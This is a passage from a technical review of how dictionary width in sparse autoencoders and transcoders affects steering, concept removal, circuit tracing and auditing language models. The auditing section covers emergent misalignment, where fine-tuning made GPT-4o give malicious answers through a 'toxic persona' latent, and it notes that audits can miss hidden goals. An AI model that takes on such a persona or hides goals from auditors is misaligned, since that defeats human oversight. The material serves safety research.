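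These studies give a researcher more reason to work on selecting latents than on changing the width. Selection more than doubled steering scores at 16,000 latents. A fourfold change in width had no visible effect in the one comparison that selected latents in the same way and measured how hard they were to steer with. However, no study has varied both selection and width on the same set of concepts, and selection can't help when a concept has no latent. Jørgensen and Hansen got better results when they excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts. They speculate that rare topics are less likely to have latents because SAE training favours frequent ones. A wider dictionary might help with such topics, but they tested only one width.

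### Removing a concept

To remove a concept, a researcher can set a group of latents $S$ to zero and add back the reconstruction error, which gives

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Steering may need only one latent, because a single direction can push the model towards a concept on any text. Zeroing a latent has no effect where the latent is inactive, so removing a concept requires zeroing every latent that carries it. In a dictionary that has split sport into ten latents, zeroing the one for tennis leaves football untouched. Even when a general latent exists, zeroing it misses the cases that more specific latents have absorbed.

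Reconstruction error matters when removing a concept, unlike in steering, because the researcher adds the error back, including any part of the concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This could give wider SAEs an advantage. Suppose each text about sport contains 10 units of the concept. A narrow SAE captures 8 of them in one latent, so zeroing it leaves 2. A wider SAE captures 9 units, but splits them across ten latents that each cover a tenth of the texts. Zeroing all ten leaves 1 unit per text, but zeroing only five leaves 5.5 on average. The researcher has to find and zero at least nine to leave less of the concept on average than with the narrow SAE, and with nine zeroed, a tenth of the texts would still contain the concept in full.

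Such gaps are especially serious in unlearning, which aims to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen. Farrell, Lau and Conmy applied SAEs to this task in 2024. SAEBench later included an unlearning test, which also has to measure what else the model loses. Suppressing more latents is more likely to remove the dangerous knowledge, but also more likely to remove related knowledge the model should keep, such as ordinary biology.

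There is little evidence on width, and most of it favours narrower dictionaries for removing concepts. It comes from the two-dataset test by Leask and colleagues and from spurious correlation removal scores, which are hard to rely on given Chanin's audit. Both results may partly reflect how many of the relevant latents the researchers found. An experiment could test this by removing latents at each width until a probe no longer detects the concept.

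A researcher who can't find every latent for a concept could instead clamp one to a negative value at every token. By the steering formula, this pushes the model away from the concept even where the latent was inactive, so one broad latent might cover cases that zeroing would miss. But it also changes activations on unrelated text, which zeroing mostly avoids. A narrow dictionary may suit this method better because its latents tend to be broader, although hedging could make the edit suppress correlated concepts too.

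## Tracing circuits

Probing and steering usually work with latents at a single layer. Circuit tracing follows a computation through the layers, for example from the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to the model's answer, "basketball". The result is a graph called a feature circuit, whose nodes are latents and whose edges are estimates of how strongly each latent affects later ones.

### Nodes, edges and errors

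Each layer of a language model has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately, using units called neurons. An SAE describes the vector at one point but not the computation between two points. Researchers can still estimate an edge between latents of two SAEs from the model's gradients, which give the effect of a small change in one latent on the other. A transcoder makes this easier. It is similar to an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so each of its latents approximates part of the MLP's computation.

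Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs of this kind at Anthropic. For each prompt, they freeze the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they have on that prompt. The remaining direct connections between latents are linear, and the edge from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. If $s$ has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. The edges into $t$ add up to its score before thresholding.

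The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the most likely next tokens and reconstruction errors. An error node holds the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to predict. It has edges going out but none coming in, because the method can't be used to trace what produced the error. If a latent has a score of 5, with 3 from other latents, 1 from a token and 1 from an error node, a fifth of its input is unexplained.

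### Faithfulness and completeness

The full graph is too large to read, so researchers keep only its most influential part. They then have to check that this part does what the whole model does. Sam Marks and colleagues, in their 2024 paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ measures the behaviour, for instance by how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. $m(M)$ is its value for the whole model, $m(C)$ is its value when every node outside the circuit is set to its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when all nodes are set this way. If these values are 3.3, 2.7 and 0.3, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8.

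A faithful circuit can still leave out a second mechanism that does the same job. To test completeness, researchers set the circuit's nodes to their average values and compute the same faithfulness ratio for the rest of the model. If $m$ falls to 0.6, this ratio is 0.1, so the circuit is nearly complete.

Error nodes complicate both scores. A circuit that includes them can be highly faithful without explaining much, while one that excludes them omits whatever the dictionary did not capture. Comparing widths requires treating error nodes the same way at each one.

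### The conflict over width

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, so less of the computation ends up in error nodes. But it may also split one step of the computation over many latents, which can be hard to see on a single prompt. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one latent that promotes the word "during", and a wide one has ten, each active in a different tenth of those contexts. For any one prompt, either graph contains a single node for this step. For a second prompt, the narrow dictionary gives the same node again, while the wide one does so only one time in ten. Someone comparing the wide dictionary's two graphs could wrongly conclude that the model has two mechanisms.

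Absorption can have a similar effect. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. A graph for a prompt about Chicago would include the general "American city" step, but a graph for a prompt about New York would not, although the model may compute both answers the same way.

The number of latents in an unpruned graph depends on L0, the average number of latents active per token, rather than on width. With 88 latents active per token, a ten-token prompt activates about 880, whether the dictionary has 300,000 latents or 10 million. A small graph therefore doesn't show that its latents are general.

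### Early tests on known tasks

Researchers can test how well a dictionary works for circuit analysis by trying it on a circuit they already understand. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task in which GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for this task in 2022. Some of the model's attention heads detect which name appears twice and where. Later heads use this information to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one.

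Makelov and colleagues first built a dictionary by hand. They assumed that an activation on prompt $p$ is roughly a sum,

$$a(p) \approx \bar a + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average activation and the other vectors represent the name to be copied, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. They computed each vector by averaging the activations over all prompts with that name or order, then subtracting $\bar a$. The task itself thus determines this dictionary's size. It needs one vector for each possible name in each role and two for the order.

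They then compared SAEs with this supervised dictionary. To test whether the SAE reconstructions were sufficient, they substituted them for the original activations at groups of heads in the circuit. To test whether the reconstructions were necessary, they replaced each activation $a$ with $\bar a + (a - \hat a)$, which keeps only the average and the reconstruction error. If the model can still choose the right name, the error contains information that the task needs, and a circuit built from the SAE's latents would miss it. They also counted how many latents they had to change to edit a name or the order of the names.

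The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on sentences from the task needed fewer changes per edit than SAEs trained on web text. Some SAEs spread the order of the names, which has only two possible values, over far more than two latents that had no clear meaning. The SAEs also tended to learn only the stronger of two relevant concepts, even when it was only slightly stronger. A circuit built from such a dictionary could have too many nodes for one concept and none for another.

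The results improved in the final version of the paper, where Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) found that some newer designs, such as Gated and TopK SAEs, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when trained on the task. Over-splitting still occurred. The improvement is a reason to suspect the older training methods before the size of a dictionary, but it gives little evidence about which size is best.

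*Sparse Feature Circuits* moved from known circuits to unknown ones. Marks and colleagues used SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M and 16,384 on Gemma 2 2B, at the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer. The SAEs were 64 times as wide as the model's activations for Pythia and about 7 times as wide for Gemma. But each model had only one SAE width, so the differences between their circuits can't be attributed to width.

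The same paper introduced SHIFT, the manual procedure behind SAEBench's spurious correlation removal score. SHIFT uses the circuit to find the latents that influence a biased classifier, so a researcher only has to inspect those before deciding which to remove. If the classifier predicts professions, the researcher might remove latents for women's names and pronouns.

### Cross-layer transcoders at several sizes

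Ameisen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on how a dictionary's size affects circuits. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The prediction for the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. They trained these transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

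| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in all layers together | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| Sparsity penalty in larger transcoders | the same | higher |
| L0 in larger transcoders | roughly the same | lower |
| Reconstruction error of the largest (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0 of the largest | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens for the largest | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

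These sizes are totals across layers. The 18-layer model has MLPs in only 17 layers, so its largest transcoder has about 590,000 latents per layer. Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error and better automated interpretability scores in both models, but Ameisen and colleagues also trained the larger ones for longer, so they attribute the improvements to size and training together. The results for the 18-layer model are easier to interpret because L0 hardly changed across its transcoders.

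One test of how much of the model a transcoder can replace swapped every MLP's output for the transcoder's and checked whether the most likely next token stayed the same. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The match rate rose with transcoder size and reached 50% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model. Errors build up from layer to layer in this test, so analyses of individual prompts add the reconstruction errors back as error nodes. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but it is unclear how much of it depends on the error nodes.

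Two scores measure this. The completeness score (distinct from completeness as defined earlier) is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt's tokens. On one prompt, the 10-million-latent cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer and with the same total number of latents, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

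The gap in the replacement score probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders. If every step loses a fifth of its input to error nodes, 64% of the influence survives two steps, but only 41% survives four. Width might matter more for circuits than for probing because these losses compound. Halving the loss to a tenth per step would raise the share that survives four steps from 41% to 66%.

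Ameisen and colleagues found that both scores, averaged over text from the Pile, a public training dataset, improved with size, with "large but diminishing returns". Switching from ordinary to cross-layer transcoders made a bigger difference. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore consider the design before adding latents.

Extra latents also take more compute here than in an SAE, because each one needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on 1 billion tokens with one H100. This transcoder would have only about 77,000 latents per layer but, by my arithmetic, roughly 65 billion weights, 25 times as many as the model has. For Gemma 2 9B, they estimate 3,844 hours for 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens.

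### Better reconstruction, slightly worse mechanisms

A transcoder can predict the MLPs' outputs well while computing them differently from the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by making the same change to the model and to the transcoder-based version of it, with attention frozen in both, and comparing the effects on later layers. One layer after the change, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the similarity fell over further layers.

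Larger dictionaries did not do better on this test. The directions of the effects agreed about equally well at all dictionary sizes, with signs of a slight decline at the largest. The magnitudes diverged badly over several layers, and more so with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes much of the error in magnitude, so this divergence may not reflect the latents themselves. A researcher who chose a transcoder by its reconstruction error or replacement score would pick the largest one, but these results give no evidence that its circuits are closer to the model's mechanism.

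Cross-layer transcoders risk hiding intermediate steps in the model's computation. For an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and Copenhagen with Denmark, the ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with latents at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but also misleading if the model really does strengthen the concept step by step. The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut because it needs fewer active latents.

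Some failures may have little to do with size. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. They note that the prompt is very unlike typical text. A transcoder with more latents might fail on it too if it were trained on the same kind of text. Freezing attention causes another gap, which no number of MLP latents would fix. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter in the prompt but did not show why the model had attended to that option.

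### Grouping latents by hand

To test how general their latents were, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. Each latent they found was active on only some of the prompts. Latents also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. The team considered using a smaller transcoder, but it would have captured less of the model's computation.

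Instead, the researchers kept the large transcoder and grouped related latents into "supernodes". In one case study, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. The researchers treat them as one supernode because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three have positive edges to the same later latents. The simplified graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a supernode that promotes its first letter, and from there to supernodes that promote "DA" and "DAG".

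The edge between two supernodes is the sum of the contributions from all latents in the first, averaged over the latents in the second. Interventions on whole supernodes then test the graph. Reversing the sign of all the activations in the supernode for a word weakened the supernode for its first letter, as the graph predicted.

Supernodes solve much of the splitting problem for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to form them automatically, by clustering decoder directions or the graph's connections, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Grouping by hand takes a lot of work, probably loses information, and depends on the prompt. For example, the three "Digital" latents belong together when the task is to form an acronym, but might not in a question about capital letters. Different members of a group can also be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to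 tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

The number of latents in a group also affects the results of experiments. The group that promotes D as the first letter had six latents, while the group that promotes A as the second letter had one. Reversing that single latent barely changed the output, partly because it acts through the "DA" group, but setting it to minus five times its original value did change the output. Someone who compared single latents could easily mistake a concept split across several latents for a weak one, or a weak concept for a split one.

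Another approach is to look for connections that hold across prompts. The weight between two latents is the same on every prompt if one counts only paths through the residual stream. But a dictionary with 10 million latents has about 50 trillion pairs, and doubling the number of latents would quadruple that. Many strong weights are also accidental. In a sample from the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected latents that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

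The weights became much easier to read when Ameisen and colleagues kept only latents that fired on two-digit addition problems. This left 2,931 prominent latents in the 18-layer model. Most connections among the remaining latents made sense. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into latents for answers ending in 5. In this case, they could train a large dictionary and cut it down to the task afterwards.

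These experiments don't show whether a small and a large transcoder give the same circuit for the same behaviour, which is the central question, because the graph scores are averages over 260 prompts. A researcher could test this by tracing one behaviour on many prompts at several widths, with L0 held fixed, and recording how many nodes are needed to reach a given faithfulness and how many of those nodes recur across prompts. If larger dictionaries need fewer error nodes but their latents recur less often, the drop in recurrence would measure the downside of splitting. Repeating the comparison after grouping latents into supernodes would show how much of that drop grouping reverses.

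### Tracing circuits in neurons

Researchers wouldn't have to choose a width if they could trace circuits in the model's own neurons, because the model fixes their number. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 in each of its 48 layers. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better on their measures than neurons with weak activations ignored. But Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, and they built a method for tracing circuits in neurons. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first compares neurons with transcoders and the second compares them with SAEs.

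On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. According to long extracts on the blog thezvi, he makes the much broader claim that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, the usual reason for training SAEs. He thinks most neurons in large language models have one central meaning, and that apparently unrelated meanings often grew out of it. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

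Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles do one main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. He also returned to GPT-2 XL, where he had interpreted only 1.7% of neurons in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but how strictly he judged what counts as one meaning could shift the figure much more.

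Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Makelov paper, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like neurons with multiple meanings. The review on thezvi warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they come from different models and Cammarata had better tools the second time. The technical paper that should let others check the audit has not appeared yet.

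Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would guarantee a complete understanding of the model. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together. A circuit could reveal such a combination, but only if the researcher knew which neurons to consider together.

Even if Cammarata is right, fixing the number of units wouldn't settle how general they should be. He writes that bigger models learn narrower neurons, such as one for the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. He expects a broad concept like deception to consist of many smaller parts. A researcher tracing circuits in a large model's neurons would still have to group the neurons, as Ameisen and colleagues do with latents. But the researcher couldn't make the units broader by training a smaller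 dictionary.

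## Auditing a model and the case for one very wide dictionary

Auditing a model means searching it for problems nobody has identified yet, such as a hidden goal or a harmful habit acquired in training. Someone who builds a probe or steers a model starts with a known concept, but an auditor has to learn from the latents which concepts matter.

A missing latent does more harm in an audit than in other tasks because it is harder to notice. A researcher who wants to detect spam sees a poor score if the dictionary has no latent for spam, and trains a linear probe instead. But an auditor whose dictionary has no latent for the model's habit of praising one company's products may see nothing unusual, and has no score that would expose the gap. Wider dictionaries have room for more concepts, so auditing is the strongest reason to train the widest one the budget allows.

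### Concept frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet

Until 2024, researchers had mostly trained SAEs on small language models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. All three used the same sparsity penalty, had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The team chose the training length of the largest SAE to give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, so the SAEs may differ in training length as well as width.

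Many of the latents would interest an auditor, including ones for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the mere existence of such latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying even if it does not lie.

The wider dictionaries covered new topics and also split old ones. One latent for San Francisco in the narrowest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the widest. Both wider SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the narrowest SAE.

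To measure coverage, the researchers gave the model phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the widest SAE. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the test misses any latent that ranks sixth or lower.

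How often a concept appears in text largely determined whether it had a latent. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. For each SAE, they found the frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was always slightly below

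$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}},$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that aren't dead. The last column of the table applies this rule.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Rarest concepts with about an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 token in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 token in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 token in 12 million |

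Anthropic's widest SAE had 32 times as many latents as its narrowest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Dead latents add no coverage, so an auditor comparing dictionaries should count live latents. The 16-million-latent SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 had about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic's widest, which had twice the nominal width.

The rule comes from concepts with single-word names, which are easy to count. Nobody can count sycophancy by searching for a word, so it is unclear how well the rule applies to the behaviours auditors care about. It is also unclear whether the relevant frequency is that in the model's training data or the SAE's, because the two data mixtures were very similar here. This matters for a habit that a model acquires late in training, which might strongly affect the model but hardly appear in the SAE's training text.

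A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state. An auditor could in principle recover the city from these two latents, but would have to notice that they represent it only in combination.

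### A concept found once in a million tokens

The table gives the expected number of training examples of a concept that appears in one token per million, and of one a thousand times rarer, at two training lengths. SAEBench used the shorter length, and Gao and colleagues used the longer one for their SAE on GPT-4.

| Frequency of the concept | 500 million tokens | 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
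| 1 token in a million | 500 | 40,000 |
| 1 token in a billion | 0.5 | 40 |

The 500 examples may be less varied than they seem. If a passage that mentions the concept usually mentions it five times, they come from only about 100 passages.

Nobody knows how many examples a latent needs. If it needs 1,000, the shorter run can't produce a latent for the first concept at any width, while the longer run could produce latents for concepts as rare as one token in 40 million. But by the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary would need about 40 million live latents for a concept that rare to have an even chance of getting one. Representing rarer concepts therefore takes both more text and more width.

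A narrow dictionary tends to miss rare concepts because training minimizes the total reconstruction error, to which rare concepts contribute little. If two latents reduce the error by the same amount each time their concepts appear, a latent for a concept found in 50 tokens per million reduces the total error 50 times as much as a latent for a concept found in 1 token per million. Training therefore tends to use the available latents for common concepts, or finer versions of them, before rare ones.

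Very rare latents also complicate the count of dead ones. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A perfect latent for a concept found once in a million tokens would fire about ten times, so it would almost certainly not be counted as dead. But if the concept appeared only once in 100 million tokens, its latent would have about a 90% chance of not firing in the sample and being counted as dead. Some of the 65% could in principle be working latents for very rare concepts, although failed training is the more likely explanation for most of them. Methods that revive dead latents have the same problem, since they could retrain a rare but working latent to do something else.

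### How large full coverage would be

OpenAI published its SAE for GPT-4 in June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper. Gao and colleagues also tested whether larger dictionaries have better latents, mostly on GPT-2 small. They tested widths including 2,048 and 131,072 latents, with L0 values as high as 512.

One of their measures was how concentrated a latent's effects are. They zeroed one latent at a time and recorded the changes in the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary, at that position and several later ones. If $v$ is the list of these $n$ changes, the measure is

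$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\lVert v\rVert_1}{\lVert v\rVert_2}\right)^2,$$

where $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\lVert v\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a tenth of the scores change equally and the rest stay the same, the result is 0.1. Latents scored between 0.10 and 0.14, compared with 0.60 for single entries of the residual stream. Another measure used a program that looks for short token patterns to predict when a latent fires.

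Both measures generally improved as the dictionaries grew. Raising L0 made the effects of latents more concentrated, up to a point, but made the token patterns less accurate. These results support wide dictionaries, though the token patterns are a poor guide for auditors. A latent for one phrase is easier to capture in a pattern than a latent for deception, so dictionaries with very specific latents probably score better on this measure. The study also predates the tests for absorption, which showed a drawback of width that its measures didn't cover.

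According to OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. The announcement gives no calculation for this range. The frequency rule gives a similar order of magnitude, because capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, with L0 fixed at 32.

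A dictionary of a billion latents would be far larger than any described so far. Even for Gemma 2 2B, which has short activation vectors, the SAE would have about 4.6 trillion weights. Templeton and colleagues reason that if each latent needs a fixed number of examples, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Scaling up from the million-latent Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on 16 billion tokens, gives about 16 trillion tokens. But Gao and colleagues measured slower growth on GPT-4, with an exponent of about 0.65, which would give about 1.4 trillion. They expect this trend to break at some point, because otherwise the number of examples per latent would shrink towards zero.

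Even a very wide dictionary will miss some of the model's features, because no foreseeable budget is enough to capture them all. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in it therefore can't conclude that the model is safe.

### Searching for the cause of emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment happens when developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, and the model starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in GPT-4o using a single wide dictionary, a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active per token. They trained the SAE on 136 billion tokens from GPT-4o's pretraining data, enough for the average latent to fire about 4 million times.

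The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and ranked all the latents by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, and adjusted the steering strength for each so that the model stayed coherent. They ended up with ten latents. Steering toward one of these latents made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

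The strongest of the ten latents, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it fires on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character without scruples, and it separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.96. The search is a useful example for auditors because nobody had to guess beforehand that the fine-tuned models had taken on something like a villain's role.

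It provides less evidence about width. By the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 2.1 million live latents reaches concepts found in about one token in 2 million. Villains' dialogue is probably much more common than that, so a smaller dictionary might have found the same thing. Four of the latents that best steered misalignment were about varieties of sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcasm in fiction, and their directions were more similar to each other than to the rest. This looks like feature splitting. With only one SAE, the researchers couldn't tell whether a narrower dictionary would have saved them some reading by having one latent for all four, or would have hidden that sarcastic advice was involved.

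The search was also easier than a real audit because Wang and colleagues already had prompts that brought out the bad behaviour, an advantage they describe as unfair. In an appendix, they report that they could also find relevant latents from the fine-tuning data alone. An auditor with that data might therefore find a problem before anyone has seen it in the model's answers.

But a known latent can't replace the search. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, and some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, mostly when they had also become incoherent. The toxic persona latent was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues think the misalignment had a different cause, and an auditor who monitored only this latent would have missed it.

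### Finding the relevant latents among millions

A very wide dictionary has too many latents for anyone to read, which is the usual objection to using one. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, which narrowed 2.1 million latents to 1,000 candidates without anyone reading a description. The amount of reading then depends on the length of the list rather than the width of the dictionary.

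The list can still contain mostly irrelevant latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search in several models. The researchers classified by hand the 200 latents whose activity changed most after fine-tuning. Most were unrelated to alignment and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. But the same relevant groups appeared in every model. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while latents for refusal and empathetic language became less active. The researchers chose about 30 latents per model to test by steering. Reading 200 descriptions at a minute each takes under four hours, so the irrelevant latents add some work but aren't a serious obstacle.

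Width may cause more trouble by changing which latents an auditor examines. Suppose the auditor examines every latent whose average activation has risen by at least 0.2, and fine-tuning raises the activation of a broad concept by 1.0. In a narrow dictionary, one latent for the concept rises by 1.0, so the auditor examines it. In a wide dictionary that splits the concept evenly into ten latents, each rises by 0.1, so the auditor examines none of them. For a specific concept, the wide dictionary can do better. If the model has started praising one company, a wide dictionary might have a latent for that company that rises by 0.3, while a narrow one has only a latent for companies in general, which rises by 0.1 and falls below the threshold.

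Wider dictionaries also produce more false leads. If one unrelated latent in 10,000 passes the threshold by chance, a dictionary with 16,384 latents produces about two false leads, and one with 2.1 million produces about 210. Steering can eliminate many of them, as it did in OpenAI's search, but testing each one takes time. Grouping similar latents before ranking them might solve the splitting problem and shorten the list, but Ameisen and colleagues had difficulty grouping latents automatically.

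An auditor who has no earlier version of the model to compare with can instead rank latents by their estimated effect on a particular answer, as Templeton and colleagues did. They gave Claude the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels" and looked for latents that made "sad" more likely than "happy". In the million-latent SAE, the top two were about wanting to be alone and about sadness. When they ranked latents by average activation and ignored those that fired strongly on the start of the text, the second and third were about the words "be" and "alone", which do much less to explain the answer. Ranking by effect works at any width, but the auditor must start with a suspicious answer. Without one, they have to search the labels for likely problems, and can miss a problem they didn't think of even if the dictionary has a latent for it.

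### Latents that stop firing when the wording changes

A dictionary can have a latent for a rare concept that fires on only some mentions of that concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with paraphrases. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent stays active when someone rewrites the text without changing its meaning. If a latent fires on 100 passages and on 65 of their paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.65.

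Huang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 using 10 million tokens. As the width grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, the average sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents fell only from 0.998 to 0.956. The drop matters because rare latents are the main attraction of wide dictionaries. But width may not be the only cause, because the number of active latents per token, $k$, also grew, reaching 128 in the widest SAE. They therefore trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents at each width, averaged over $k$, and at each $k$, averaged over width.

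| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Width made almost no difference. The decline came from $k$, and the researchers traced it to the cut-off between the latents a TopK SAE keeps and those it drops. With a larger $k$, the scores around the cut-off are closer together, so a small change in wording can push a latent below it. At $k = 32$, the last latent kept and the first dropped had nearly equal scores on 10% of the texts, compared with 54% at $k = 128$. Active latents closest to the cut-off dropped out in 94% of paraphrases, and those farthest above it in less than 1%.

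This leaves an auditor with conflicting advice on L0. Raising it helped in Kantamneni and colleagues' probing experiments, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 mixes concepts together. A higher $k$ also improved reconstruction in Huang and colleagues' SAEs. These tests used different models and SAE designs. JumpReLU SAEs don't have a shared cut-off of this kind, so an auditor could try one before giving up a higher L0.

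The experiment also provides little evidence about the latents that matter most in an audit. Huang and colleagues called a latent rare if it fired on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, and excluded rarer ones because they had too few examples to measure them. A latent for the concept found once in a million tokens would be at least 5,000 times rarer than any in their sample. Their training runs were also short, and longer runs gave lower sensitivity. At the narrowest width, sensitivity was 0.802 after 200,000 tokens and 0.650 after 10 million. Some of the loss in activity may even be correct, since a latent that tracks a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase removes that word.

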